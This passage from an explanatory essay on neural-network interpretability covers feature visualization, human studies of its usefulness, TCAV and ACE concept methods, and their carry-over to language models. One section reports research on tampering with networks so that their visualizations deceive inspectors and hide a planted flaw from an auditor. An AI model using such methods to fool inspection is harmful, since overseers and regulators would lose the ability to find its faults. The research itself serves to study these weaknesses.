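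The differences were larger in the later blocks, and training seems to be the cause. CLIP, the OpenAI network trained on images with their captions, has units that respond to an idea more than to a shape. The optimized image for one of them resembles skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activate it include zombies and bloody weapons. Transformers trained only to classify ImageNet had units for particular objects or backgrounds instead. The late features of InceptionV1, which include detectors for many kinds of dog, are therefore a poor guide to what a network trained on captions will learn.

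Zimmermann and his co-authors judged these pictures unsuitable for their experiment and tested the transformers only with photographs. The method adds random noise to the image, and without a large amount of it the images became unintelligible again. They considered adding so much noise close to a random search for images that happen to activate a unit. The objection is serious but not decisive, because noise also removes fragile patterns, much as random shifts do for InceptionV1, and the amount of noise falls to zero by the end. People could have taken the same test with these pictures, and a low score would have supported the objection.

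With sparse autoencoders, researchers don't have to choose between single units. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a manual review of autoencoder features from all the layers of three transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 (which learned without labels) and a model trained on labels. Some features respond to edges, curves and low-frequency textures, as in convolutional networks. Others are more abstract, such as one that responds to the foreheads of many different animals. This is the best support so far for the first half of the universality claim, because a transformer's design does not force it to process images the way InceptionV1 does.

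The other half of the claim is that different networks connect these features in similar ways. To test it, researchers would have to compare the weights that build a curve detector in InceptionV1 with those that build one in, for example, VGG19. Cammarata and his co-authors planned to compare models in a third article on curve detectors, but the Distill series ended without it.

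## How far can feature visualizations be trusted?

Cammarata and his co-authors checked their visualizations of curve detectors against labeled photographs, drawn curves and the network's weights. Someone who names a feature just by looking at its visualization has made none of these checks. How far they can trust the picture then depends on whether it helps people predict what activates the channel, whether it reflects what drives the network on real photographs, and whether somebody could have faked it.

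### Intuition without tests

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition and that this had sometimes produced "illusory progress". Their two examples were saliency maps and studies of single neurons. They wanted researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into hypotheses that could be proved false. "This channel detects fur" becomes such a hypothesis once somebody adds a prediction, such as that painting over the fur in a photograph will lower the channel's activation.

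They also warned that such a picture can mislead viewers into assuming that it shows everything the neuron does, that the neuron handles a clearly defined part of the task, and that the whole network behaves as the neuron does. The cat-and-car channel in mixed4e contradicts at least the first two assumptions, because it responds to both cats and cars but a single picture of it could show only a cat.

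An essay published by Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that while the program adjusts the image to raise the activation, researchers also adjust the program by trial and error until its images look readable. If ten settings produce speckle and the eleventh produces a dog's head, researchers publish the eleventh. Readable pictures are therefore poor evidence that a network's features are readable. The essay compares this to exploratory analysis in psychology, which can suggest a hypothesis but can't test it. The dog's head may still really activate the channel, but to find out whether the picture is a good guide, people have to use it to predict something new.

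### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such experiment on the middle layers of a network, InceptionV1. In each trial, as in the later comparison of nine networks, a participant saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. The example images were either optimized with Google's 2017 method or real photographs from ImageNet. One of the new photographs came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, and guessing would score 50 percent.

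In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 percent of the time with optimized images and 92 percent with photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than chance. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

Scores in a two-choice test overstate how often someone knows the answer. Someone who knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest scores k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 82 percent therefore corresponds to knowing the answer 64 percent of the time, and 92 percent to knowing it 84 percent of the time.

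The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72 percent with optimized images and 91 percent with photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they scored 64 and 73 percent. The exact size of the gap is uncertain with so few participants, but they did better with photographs however the researchers presented the examples.

People who had worked with convolutional networks did no better than people who had not. Channels that the researchers chose for their clear pictures, most of them from the appendix of *Feature Visualization*, scored only slightly higher than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This makes it less likely that the published pictures were exceptional, though all the hand-picked channels came from the pooling branch of their blocks.

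The comparison may seem unfair, because it is easier to match a photograph with other photographs than with a swirl of eyes and fur. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs as the test, but optimized images might still show something that photographs don't. The researchers also designed the task to get the best possible performance and compared only the extremes of each channel's range, so the scores are weak evidence of how well people could judge photographs that activate a channel moderately.

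### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

The Google researchers' main argument for optimization was that it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. If so, people who have seen the optimized images should be good at predicting what happens when the cause is removed. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this prediction in 2021.

They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a plain color. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly. If the channel detects dogs' heads, for example, the copy with a covered paw should activate it more strongly than the copy with a covered head.

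The study involved 323 crowd workers, and the main analysis covers 50 people in each of five groups. Each group saw different examples:

- nine optimized images;
- nine photographs that activated the channel most;
- five of these photographs and four optimized images;
- photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch;
- no examples at all.

People with optimized images chose correctly about 67 percent of the time. People with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture scored 66 or 67 percent, and people with no examples scored 60 percent, so examples added only about seven points. Two simple rules that used no examples were right about 63 percent of the time. One was to choose the copy that left the main object uncovered, and the other was to choose the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. The study's two lead authors took the test as experts and scored only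 one to six points higher than the crowd workers.

In this task, optimized images were neither better nor worse than photographs at revealing causes. Photographs had done better in the earlier experiment, including when the team repeated it online with crowd workers. The new result counts against the claim that optimization isolates causes in a way that people can use, but the test was imprecise. A square of that size covers about a sixth of the photograph and can hide a dog's eye, its ear and some of the lawn together. People also did better when the two squares had very different effects, so a more precise way of removing parts might give a clearer result.

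### Networks altered to display the wrong picture

Both experiments used ordinary networks. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that the feature visualizations were unrelated to how the units behave on photographs.

They began with a unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 that responds to feathers, F, and another that responds to donuts, D. They also trained a small separate network, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of feature visualization. This is easy because optimization starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph, and E was right 99.49 percent of the time. Three more units combine the signals:

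B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a large constant, say 100. Suppose a photograph of a feather activates F at 8 and D at 1. E is 1, so B is max(0, 1 − 100) = 0, C is 8 and A is 8, the same as the original feather unit. During optimization E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The program then follows the gradient of the donut unit and draws a donut, although A ignores donuts in photographs.

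Geirhos and his co-authors did this for the whole last layer, giving every unit another unit's picture. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They could also make a unit display the *Mona Lisa* by replacing D with a filter whose weights were a copy of the painting.

Their other method uses the strength of the activation instead of a separate classifier. Optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added a computation that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. After this change, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly identical visualizations, while the network's accuracy did not change.

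Anyone who inspects the design of such a network could notice the added parts. But *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) showed that pictures can be faked without changing a network's design and with little loss of accuracy. In one case, the picture for a ResNet-50's wolf spider unit was made to show the eyes and spotted fur of a Dalmatian, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 percent.

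As a simple check, they also proposed comparing the picture with the photographs that activate the unit most. About seven in ten of the wolf spider unit's top 100 photographs were the same before and after the change, and only one showed a Dalmatian. An inspector looking at them would therefore see mostly spiders and doubt the picture. The check needs suitable test photographs, and Bareeva and colleagues warn that it may work less well on unusual inputs. Nanfack and colleagues have also shown that retraining can change a unit's top photographs, so someone trying to deceive an inspector might alter both the picture and the top photographs.

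### Do optimized images and photographs activate the same channels?

Because few people study sabotaged networks, Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar separation in an ordinary InceptionV1. If the visualization for "airplane" explains how the network recognizes airplanes, it should activate roughly the same channels in the layers before the last as photographs of airplanes do.

They chose ten classes and made ten pictures of each. For each layer, they ranked all the activations from a picture and all those from a photograph, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. They scaled the results so that 1 is the typical agreement between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the agreement between photographs of different classes.

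Through the first two-thirds of the network, the pictures scored close to 0. In these layers, a picture of the airplane class was no more like a photograph of an airplane than a photograph of a pizza was. The scores rose only in the last third. Geirhos and his co-authors conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They suggest this may be why photographs helped people more in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

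Their conclusion is somewhat too broad. The ranking covers every position in a layer, so it depends on the background and layout as well as the features. Two photographs of airplanes may both have sky at the top, but an optimized image need not. The researchers also tested only visualizations of units in the last layer, where they knew what each unit should detect, but most of the Google pictures show channels in earlier layers. Still, they are right that the low scores in the middle layers are troubling. Researchers describe these layers as detecting parts of objects, so a picture containing the parts of an airplane should activate the same detectors as a photograph of one.

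Photographs that strongly activate a unit would pass this check automatically, because they are photographs. The check can therefore expose a bad optimized image, but an image that passes is not necessarily a good explanation.

### What can anybody infer from the strongest image?

Better optimization would not remove every problem, since the highest point of a function reveals little about the rest of it. Geirhos and his co-authors proved a version of this. They treat a unit as a function f that gives each image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that feature visualization works perfectly and gives the viewer the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations. The viewer then has to predict f(x) for any other image x.

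Suppose an image is a single pixel whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. One unit's activation stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. Another unit's activation rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. Black gives both units their lowest activation and white gives both their highest, so a viewer can be shown the same two pictures for each unit. But at a brightness of 0.5, the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1. Guessing 0.5 is off by 0.5 for both units, and any other guess is further off for one of them, so the viewer can do no better across the two units than a guess they could have made without the pictures.

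The theorem extends this to neural networks, including trained ones. For any unit and any method of predicting activations from its pictures, there is a unit with the same pictures for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The viewer can't even reliably predict whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true if the viewer knows that the function only rises, or that it consists of straight pieces, as it does in a network like InceptionV1 without its normalization steps. Recovering the whole function is guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in one variable. Knowing that the function changes slowly enough can at least let the viewer tell whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

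These are worst-case results. They count an error on any possible image, including noise that no camera would produce, and they don't show that training tends to produce the misleading units. Geirhos and his co-authors leave open how often it does. They also say the argument extends to the photographs that activate a unit most, yet people scored 92 percent with those. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the pictures may still be useful. A viewer who reads one unit correctly can't tell from the pictures alone whether the next reading is also correct.

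The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. To test this, the researchers started optimization from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. They compared this with people's scores on 84 units of InceptionV1, taken from the later comparison of networks of different sizes. Units whose gradients turned less at the start tended to be easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and score. The researchers found no relationship when they instead measured how far the whole path deviated from a straight line, and they call the evidence preliminary.

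### Finding planted flaws

People who inspect a network usually want to find its mistakes rather than predict its activations. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and his co-authors planted flaws in a network and had people look for them with tools that generate images. Because the researchers knew which flaws they had planted, they could count both the flaws people found and the ones they missed. The patch test for activation atlases couldn't count missed flaws, since nobody knows how many other mistakes the atlas failed to reveal.

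Bareeva and colleagues also studied a planted flaw, though without human inspectors. They gave a weapon classifier wrong labels during training, so that it called every assault rifle harmless. Before they altered the network, the picture for its rifle feature clearly showed a rifle, which could have led an inspector to the flaw. Afterward, the picture showed a penguin, although the feature still detected rifles just as well. Feature visualization could therefore have helped find an accidental mistake, but not one that somebody wanted to hide.

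*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) returns to the standard that Leavitt and Morcos set and applies it to debugging. It argues that a claim about a network's internal fault is properly testable only if it identifies a stable cause, predicts the effect of an intervention and specifies in advance what would count as failure. "This channel detects dogs" meets none of these conditions, while "Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a whale will change its label to 'great white shark'" meets at least the second. The paper finds that methods based on interventions and circuits meet the standard better than others, though it says they too have structural limits.

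### What defenders of the method reply

Defenders point out that photographs contain correlations of their own, such as dogs with lawns. The first experiment by Borowski and colleagues could not detect whether people confused the two, because the new photographs contained the same correlations. Someone who wrongly believed that a dog channel detected grass would still pick the photograph of a dog on a lawn and get the answer right, which seriously limits what can be concluded from the 92 percent. The experiment with covered squares could detect the confusion, at least when the square hid the dog and left the grass, and optimized images still did no better than photographs in that experiment.

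A second reply is that nobody meant the pictures to be used alone. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and called it a building block to combine with other tools. Critics largely agree. Geirhos and his co-authors recommend using the pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs. But adding photographs isn't enough. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, the group that saw a mixture of the two did no better than the others. The work on curve detectors supports this reply better, because drawn curves and a hand-built circuit could have contradicted the pictures.

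Defenders can also say that faking a picture requires access to the network. Geirhos and his co-authors concede that such tampering may rarely be plausible. A researcher who studies InceptionV1 with weights from a trusted source has little reason to worry about it. A regulator has more reason to worry, because the company under inspection supplies the network and may have something to hide. Some researchers had proposed feature visualization for this kind of audit, but the evidence is against relying on it there. The defense also doesn't apply to the comparison of activations, which Geirhos and his co-authors made on an unaltered network.

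### Newer methods and their tests

Two newer methods are designed to keep optimized images closer to photographs. Fel, Boissin and colleagues introduced MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). Like the 2017 method, it treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its bright and dark bands). MACO keeps the magnitudes fixed and changes only the phases.

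MACO fixes the strength of each wave, so if the finest wave starts one hundredth as strong as the coarsest, it is still one hundredth as strong after thousands of steps. The 2017 encoding only slows the growth of fine waves. MACO's developers say its constraint keeps images within the space of natural ones, which overstates its effect. An image with realistic magnitudes and random phases looks like clouds, so the constraint prevents strong speckle but doesn't ensure a recognizable object. It also gives every channel's picture the same mixture of coarse and fine detail, which may not suit a channel that detects fine stripes.

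The team reports that MACO gives clearly better results than earlier methods, both by eye and on the team's own benchmark. The team also says that MACO works on large modern networks without a second network trained to imitate photographs. However, Bareeva and colleagues found preliminary evidence that their manipulation, which makes visualizations deceptive, also works on MACO.

Besides pursuing a strong response, the program in *VITAL* (2025) tries to make the activations inside the network follow the distribution that real images produce. Earlier methods had matched only averages and variances, which can miss large differences. The lists 1, 1, 4 and 0, 3, 3 both have an average of 2 and a variance of 2, but the first describes one strong response among weak ones and the second describes two fairly strong responses and a zero. VITAL detects the mismatch by sorting both lists and comparing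 them entry by entry, which gives differences of 1, 2 and 1.

VITAL's developers report that the target network classified its images as the intended class more accurately than MACO's. This alone would be weak evidence, because adversarial noise can also get the right label from the network it was made for. But VITAL also far outscored all the other methods when a different network, CLIP, judged the images, and people in two studies found that its images better described given labels or images.

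VITAL's use of real images can bring correlations back into the pictures, as a learned prior can. Its user studies also measured how well a picture matches a label, while the earlier experiments measured whether it helps people predict what activates a unit. A picture can match the label "lawn mower" very well without helping anyone predict whether a photograph of a mower in a garage will activate the unit.

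## How did this work differ from testing with human concepts at the same laboratory?

Feature visualization produces a picture, and a person has to name what it shows. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) works in the opposite direction. A person chooses a concept, such as stripes, and gets a number that indicates how consistently the concept pushes the network toward a class, such as "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, another group at Google Brain, introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* in November 2017, the same month *Feature Visualization* appeared.

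Like Olah's group, Kim and her co-authors were dissatisfied with saliency maps. They objected that people don't think in pixels, that each map explains only one photograph, and that a reader can't use it to test a particular idea. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, the maps still don't show how much ears matter to the class "cat".

### From a set of images to a score

The method has five steps:

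1. A person collects images that show the concept, and a set of random images. The concept does not have to be one of the network's classes. For some tests, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
2. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer.
3. It trains a linear classifier, which finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing toward the concept's side, is the concept activation vector, v.
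4. For each photograph x of the class, the program computes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the layer's activations and takes its dot product with v. The result, S(x) = ∇h(x) · v, is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move in the direction of the concept.
5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S(x) is positive.

The 2017 article on feature visualization defined a direction with one weight per channel, while Kim and her co-authors gave every neuron its own weight. In mixed4c, their vector therefore has 100,352 numbers instead of 512, and its response can depend on where something appears in the picture.

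The following numbers are invented. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, one for sharp edges between light and dark and one for greenery. Their activations average 5 and 2 for the striped images, and 1 and 5 for the random images. For simplicity, take the difference between the averages, (4, −3), as the concept's direction. Scaled to a length of 1, it is (0.8, −0.6). Four zebra photographs then give these results:

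| Photograph | Slope of "zebra" logit, edges | Slope of "zebra" logit, greenery | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.04 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the score is 0.75. Photograph C counts as much as photograph B, although its logit barely changes. The person who collected the images calls the direction "stripes", but it also has a negative weight for greenery, because the striped images happened to contain less of it than the random ones.

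### The test against chance

Any two sets of images produce a direction, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and her co-authors trained the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. A concept with no consistent effect should score 0.5 on average, so they discarded any concept whose average did not differ significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. The test removed dots, which had scored high for "zebra" in one early layer, mixed4a. In every case that passed, stripes were the most important of the textures tested.

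Passing the test shows that an effect is consistent, but not that it is large. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 of them has a standard error of about 0.0045, so even an average of 0.52 would pass easily. The test also reuses the same concept images every time, so it can't detect badly chosen ones.

In many of their experiments, Kim and her co-authors replaced the random images with images of other concepts, such as dots and meshes when the concept was stripes. The score then shows whether the class depends more on stripes than on the alternatives.

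### What the scores showed

The group tested InceptionV1 and the later Inception V3. Some results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines, but others suggested bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the scores for "ping-pong ball" confirmed an association with one race that other researchers had already noticed.

Kim and her co-authors also revisited the dumbbell example from 2015. They collected 30 pictures for each of several concepts and found that "arms" mattered more to the dumbbell class than the others. This is better evidence than the original pictures because it measures the network's response to photographs of dumbbells and could have contradicted the 2015 explanation. It still does not show that InceptionV1 depends on the arm to recognize a dumbbell, since a positive score means only that a tiny step toward "arms" would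 raise the dumbbell logit.

Kim and her co-authors also used the classifiers from step 3 to get quantitative evidence for another claim from 2015, that higher layers detect more abstract things. They measured how accurately each classifier separated new images of its concept from other images. Accuracy was high throughout the network for colors, but rose in the later layers for objects and people.

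In a medical test, the network graded eye disease in diabetics from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors use. For grade 1, they were also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor the group consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight. She could discuss the network in her own vocabulary, which would have been harder with pictures of channels.

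### Captions whose importance was known

Researchers usually can't check an explanation of a network's behavior because nobody knows what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues built a case in which they knew roughly what it relied on. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. They trained four networks on versions of this collection that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption, from never to always.

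The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it had learned to use the photograph or the caption. If accuracy stayed high, the network was relying on the photograph. All four networks relied more on the photograph than on the caption for cabs, but for cucumbers this varied by network. The TCAV scores for the concepts "image" and "caption" closely followed these results.

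The group then asked 50 crowd workers to judge from saliency maps whether the image or the caption mattered more, using only the networks trained on fully correct and fully random captions. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their maps, then rated the importance of the image and of the caption from 1 to 10. The workers identified the more important one only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. They were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, with the network trained on fully correct captions, they wrongly thought the caption mattered more.

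The experiment is strong evidence against reading saliency maps in this way, but weaker evidence for TCAV. No workers saw the TCAV scores, so the experiment compared people's readings of saliency maps with the raw output of TCAV. The researchers also told the workers which two concepts to consider and gave TCAV the same two, so the result doesn't show whether either method would reveal a caption that nobody had thought to ask about. The experiment also left out feature visualizations, so it doesn't show which of Google's two approaches works better.

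### Asking about a concept or looking for one

The main difference between the programs is that somebody using TCAV must already suspect that a concept matters to the model. Anyone could have collected pictures of baseballs and computed their score for "great white shark", but nobody had a reason to before the activation atlas suggested a link. TCAV also can't test a feature that people have no concept for and can't collect examples of.

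Feature visualization can show people things they were not looking for, but it doesn't measure how often a feature matters to a class, and people may misname the feature, as can easily happen with the cat-and-car channel. TCAV avoids this particular mistake because it doesn't require a concept to correspond to one channel, but people using it can still mislabel a direction, as in the greenery example.

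Channel attribution measures how much a channel contributes to a class, taking its activation into account, while TCAV uses only the slope of the logit to measure its sensitivity to a concept. A photograph without stripes therefore still counts toward the score for stripes if adding some would raise the "zebra" logit. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* described TCAV as contemporaneous work that does "attribution to learned combination of channels". The description is fair in that both methods connect something inside the network to a class.

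The two groups knew each other's work. Justin Gilmer, the acting editor of the *Building Blocks* article, was an author of the TCAV paper, and Martin Wattenberg, another of its authors, gave feedback on the article. Kim and her co-authors thanked Olah for sharing early work on channel attribution, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert for the use of their DeepDream code.

They used that code to draw their concept directions and compared each picture with what they expected the concept to look like. The directions for knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies produced recognizable patterns.

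Kim and her co-authors also sorted photographs by how closely their activations matched a direction. With a direction learned from pictures of CEOs, the three most similar images of stripes were all pinstripes, perhaps because of the CEOs' suits and ties. A direction labeled "CEO" may therefore partly represent suits. They suggested that such sorting could reveal biases in the images that people choose to define a concept.

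### Finding the concepts automatically

People may fail to ask about the right concepts, so a program could propose some. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, including Kim, developed a method for this, called ACE, while Ghorbani was an intern at Google Brain (*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, 2019). The program takes 50 photographs of one class and cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 pieces to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges every piece to the size of a full photograph, runs it through the network and sorts the pieces into 25 groups by their activations. It keeps the 40 pieces closest to the center of each group and drops groups whose pieces come from too few photographs. Finally, it computes a TCAV score for each remaining group. As with feature visualization, a person only has to name what the method finds, but does so by looking at pieces of real photographs instead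 of generated images.

For "basketball", the most important group showed the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and his co-authors inspected 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them. Their explanation is therefore better supported than the earlier ones about arms and noodles.

In a test with about 30 people, participants had to find the one image out of six that didn't belong. They were right 99 percent of the time with ACE's groups and 97 percent with concepts that people had labeled by hand. When other participants described a group in one word, a little over half chose the most common word or a synonym. Removing the five most important groups from photographs made the network, Inception V3, misclassify more than 80 percent of the photographs it had previously labeled correctly. For 20 of the 100 classes tested, it recognized more than 80 percent of images that contained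 only pieces from the four most important groups, scattered at random on a blank background.

ACE sometimes returns meaningless groups or splits one idea into several, such as wavy, calm and shiny ocean. It also uses only photographs of the class being explained. It could probably find that the model associates noodles with woks, but not that it associates baseballs with sharks, because photographs of sharks don't contain baseballs. The atlas revealed that confusion because its sample came from all the classes.

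Kim's group ended the TCAV paper by suggesting that concepts from a network that outperforms people might help people improve. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), including Kim, tested this idea in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* using AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They extracted concepts from the network and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving such positions. The study was small, but it suggests that people can learn useful concepts that originated in a network.

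### How concept vectors fare now

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the direction TCAV computes for a concept varies less between runs as the number of random images grows. With ten times as many images, its variance falls to about a tenth. They confirmed this on images, tables, text, and networks that combine images with text. But in most settings the variance of the TCAV score hardly fell, and they warn that a user might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

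The cause is the counting in step 5. Suppose a different batch of random images changes the direction in the zebra example from (0.8, −0.6) to (0.6, −0.8). For photograph C, S(x) falls from 0.06 to −0.06, and the score drops from 0.75 to 0.5, which means no effect. Using more random images makes the direction more precise, but if the true value for a photograph is exactly zero, its estimate is still equally likely to be positive or negative. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores.

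Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, prefer to replace the all-or-nothing count. They use all the images to find one direction, then count each photograph as a fraction that depends on how far S(x) is above or below zero relative to its uncertainty. If photograph C's value of 0.06 has a standard deviation of 0.12, the photograph counts as 0.69 instead of 1. Under their assumptions, this fraction is the probability that the true value is positive. This seems the better remedy because it removes the cause of the instability, though the guarantees depend on the errors following a normal distribution.

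Neither remedy ensures that the direction represents the labeled concept. *Explaining Explainability*, by Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), shows that a vector can mix its concept with related ones, that vectors for the same concept in different layers need not have the same effect, and that a vector can represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". In a network for diagnosing skin cancer, this mixing made the results impossible to interpret, and the choice of comparison images substantially changed what a vector represented. *ICON decomposition* (2026) also describes how a concept's score absorbs the contributions of correlated concepts. Nicolson and colleagues advise computing vectors for several layers and comparing those of related concepts before trusting a score.

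## What did the study of language models take from this work?

Olah left Google Brain for OpenAI between March 2018 and March 2019, led interpretability research there, and later co-founded Anthropic. Schubert was also at OpenAI by March 2019, when Google presented *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* as joint work with "colleagues at OpenAI". Carter was still at Google that month, co-wrote *Zoom In* with the OpenAI researchers a year later, and was working with Olah at Anthropic by October 2023. Mordvintsev stayed at Google and turned to neural cellular automata, grids of cells that all run the same small trained network and together grow into a picture.

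Olah and Carter, who had worked on vision networks, study language models at Anthropic. Language models are programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next. Some of the later papers credit the vision work, but others credit different predecessors, and the methods in those papers may resemble the Distill work without having come from it.

### Optimizing a sentence

Feature visualization works on images because a program can change a pixel's color in small steps, such as raising its green value by 0.01. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a program can't change one token into another in small steps. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, which a program can adjust by following the gradient, but the result usually matches no real token. When Bäuerle and Wexler tried this on the language model BERT in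 2018, replacing the optimized numbers with the nearest real token could leave the activation low.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, let the program test only real tokens. For a neuron with activation f(t) on the prompt t, it maximizes

f(t) − λ · H(t)

where H(t) is the prompt's average surprise. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it after the preceding tokens. The penalty discourages gibberish, much as total variation discourages speckle in an image. The program works as follows:

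1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens, and choose eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would improve the objective at each position of a prompt, and keep the 512 most promising tokens per position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, change one token in each copy to one of these candidates, and run all 256 copies through the model.
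4. For each value of λ, keep the copy with the highest score, then return to step 2.

The gradient describes only small changes, and swapping a token is a large one, so the program uses the gradient to suggest candidates and then measures their real effect in step 3. It runs for 300 rounds, and every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt to avoid getting stuck.

Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an openly available language model, that responds to phrases such as "for example". They found the prompt "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", which has an activation of 7.34 and an average surprise of 3.48. A nearly unreadable prompt reached an activation of 10.16, with an average surprise of 8.16. Each prompt's score is its activation minus λ times its average surprise. The unreadable prompt scores higher when λ is 0.1 (9.3 to 7.0),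 and the readable one scores higher when λ is 1 (3.9 to 2.0). The program keeps prompts for several values of λ, so the user can decide afterward how much readability to give up.

Optimization revealed responses that ordinary text would rarely show. The neuron responded to the misspelling "exmaple", and it responded more strongly to odd combinations such as "for EX'd example" than to most normal phrases. Among prompts with a surprise of about 4, the optimized ones produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the strongest examples from 500 million tokens of real text.

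But the method has the same weakness as a picture of a channel. Someone who saw only the strongest prompts would miss that the neuron also responds to many unrelated prompts at activations below 5. The results also varied greatly, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs from different random prompts. Thompson and colleagues also tried random directions in the model's activations. When they considered only reasonably fluent prompts, searching 100 million tokens of real text gave slightly better results than optimization.

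Thompson and colleagues built on the Google work, citing both *Inceptionism* and *Feature Visualization*. They call their method "dreaming" because text has nothing to visualize. Their search procedure, however, comes from research on adversarial prompts, which push a model to produce content its developers tried to prevent.

Most researchers still read the real text that activates a feature most strongly, partly because this takes less computing time than optimizing prompts. Optimizing one prompt takes about 200 seconds on a graphics processor, and the program has to start again for every feature. Running a large collection of text through the model once yields examples for all of its features.

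### A map of features

Anthropic's researchers inherited methods from the vision work, along with the problem that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) begins with an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and compares it to a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests.

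They first tried to prevent such neurons by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a model that has a single on-or-off neuron. Its input contains one of four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron detects only feature A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average surprise of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average surprise is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimizes average surprise, so it favors the neuron with two meanings.

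Bricken and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders to split the activations of a finished model into features, each with its own direction. They obtained 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. They used UMAP, the method used for the activation atlases, to map these in two dimensions together with 512 features from a smaller autoencoder. Readers can explore the map interactively, and the article's other displays show the text that activates each feature.

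The feature map looks like an activation atlas, but each of its points represents a single feature, while each cell of an atlas shows the average of many whole activation vectors. An atlas gives one icon to a position that contains both sand and water. A feature map would have separate points for sand and water, and the autoencoder would give the amount of each. Unlike the atlas, the feature map does not show which combinations of features a network commonly uses.

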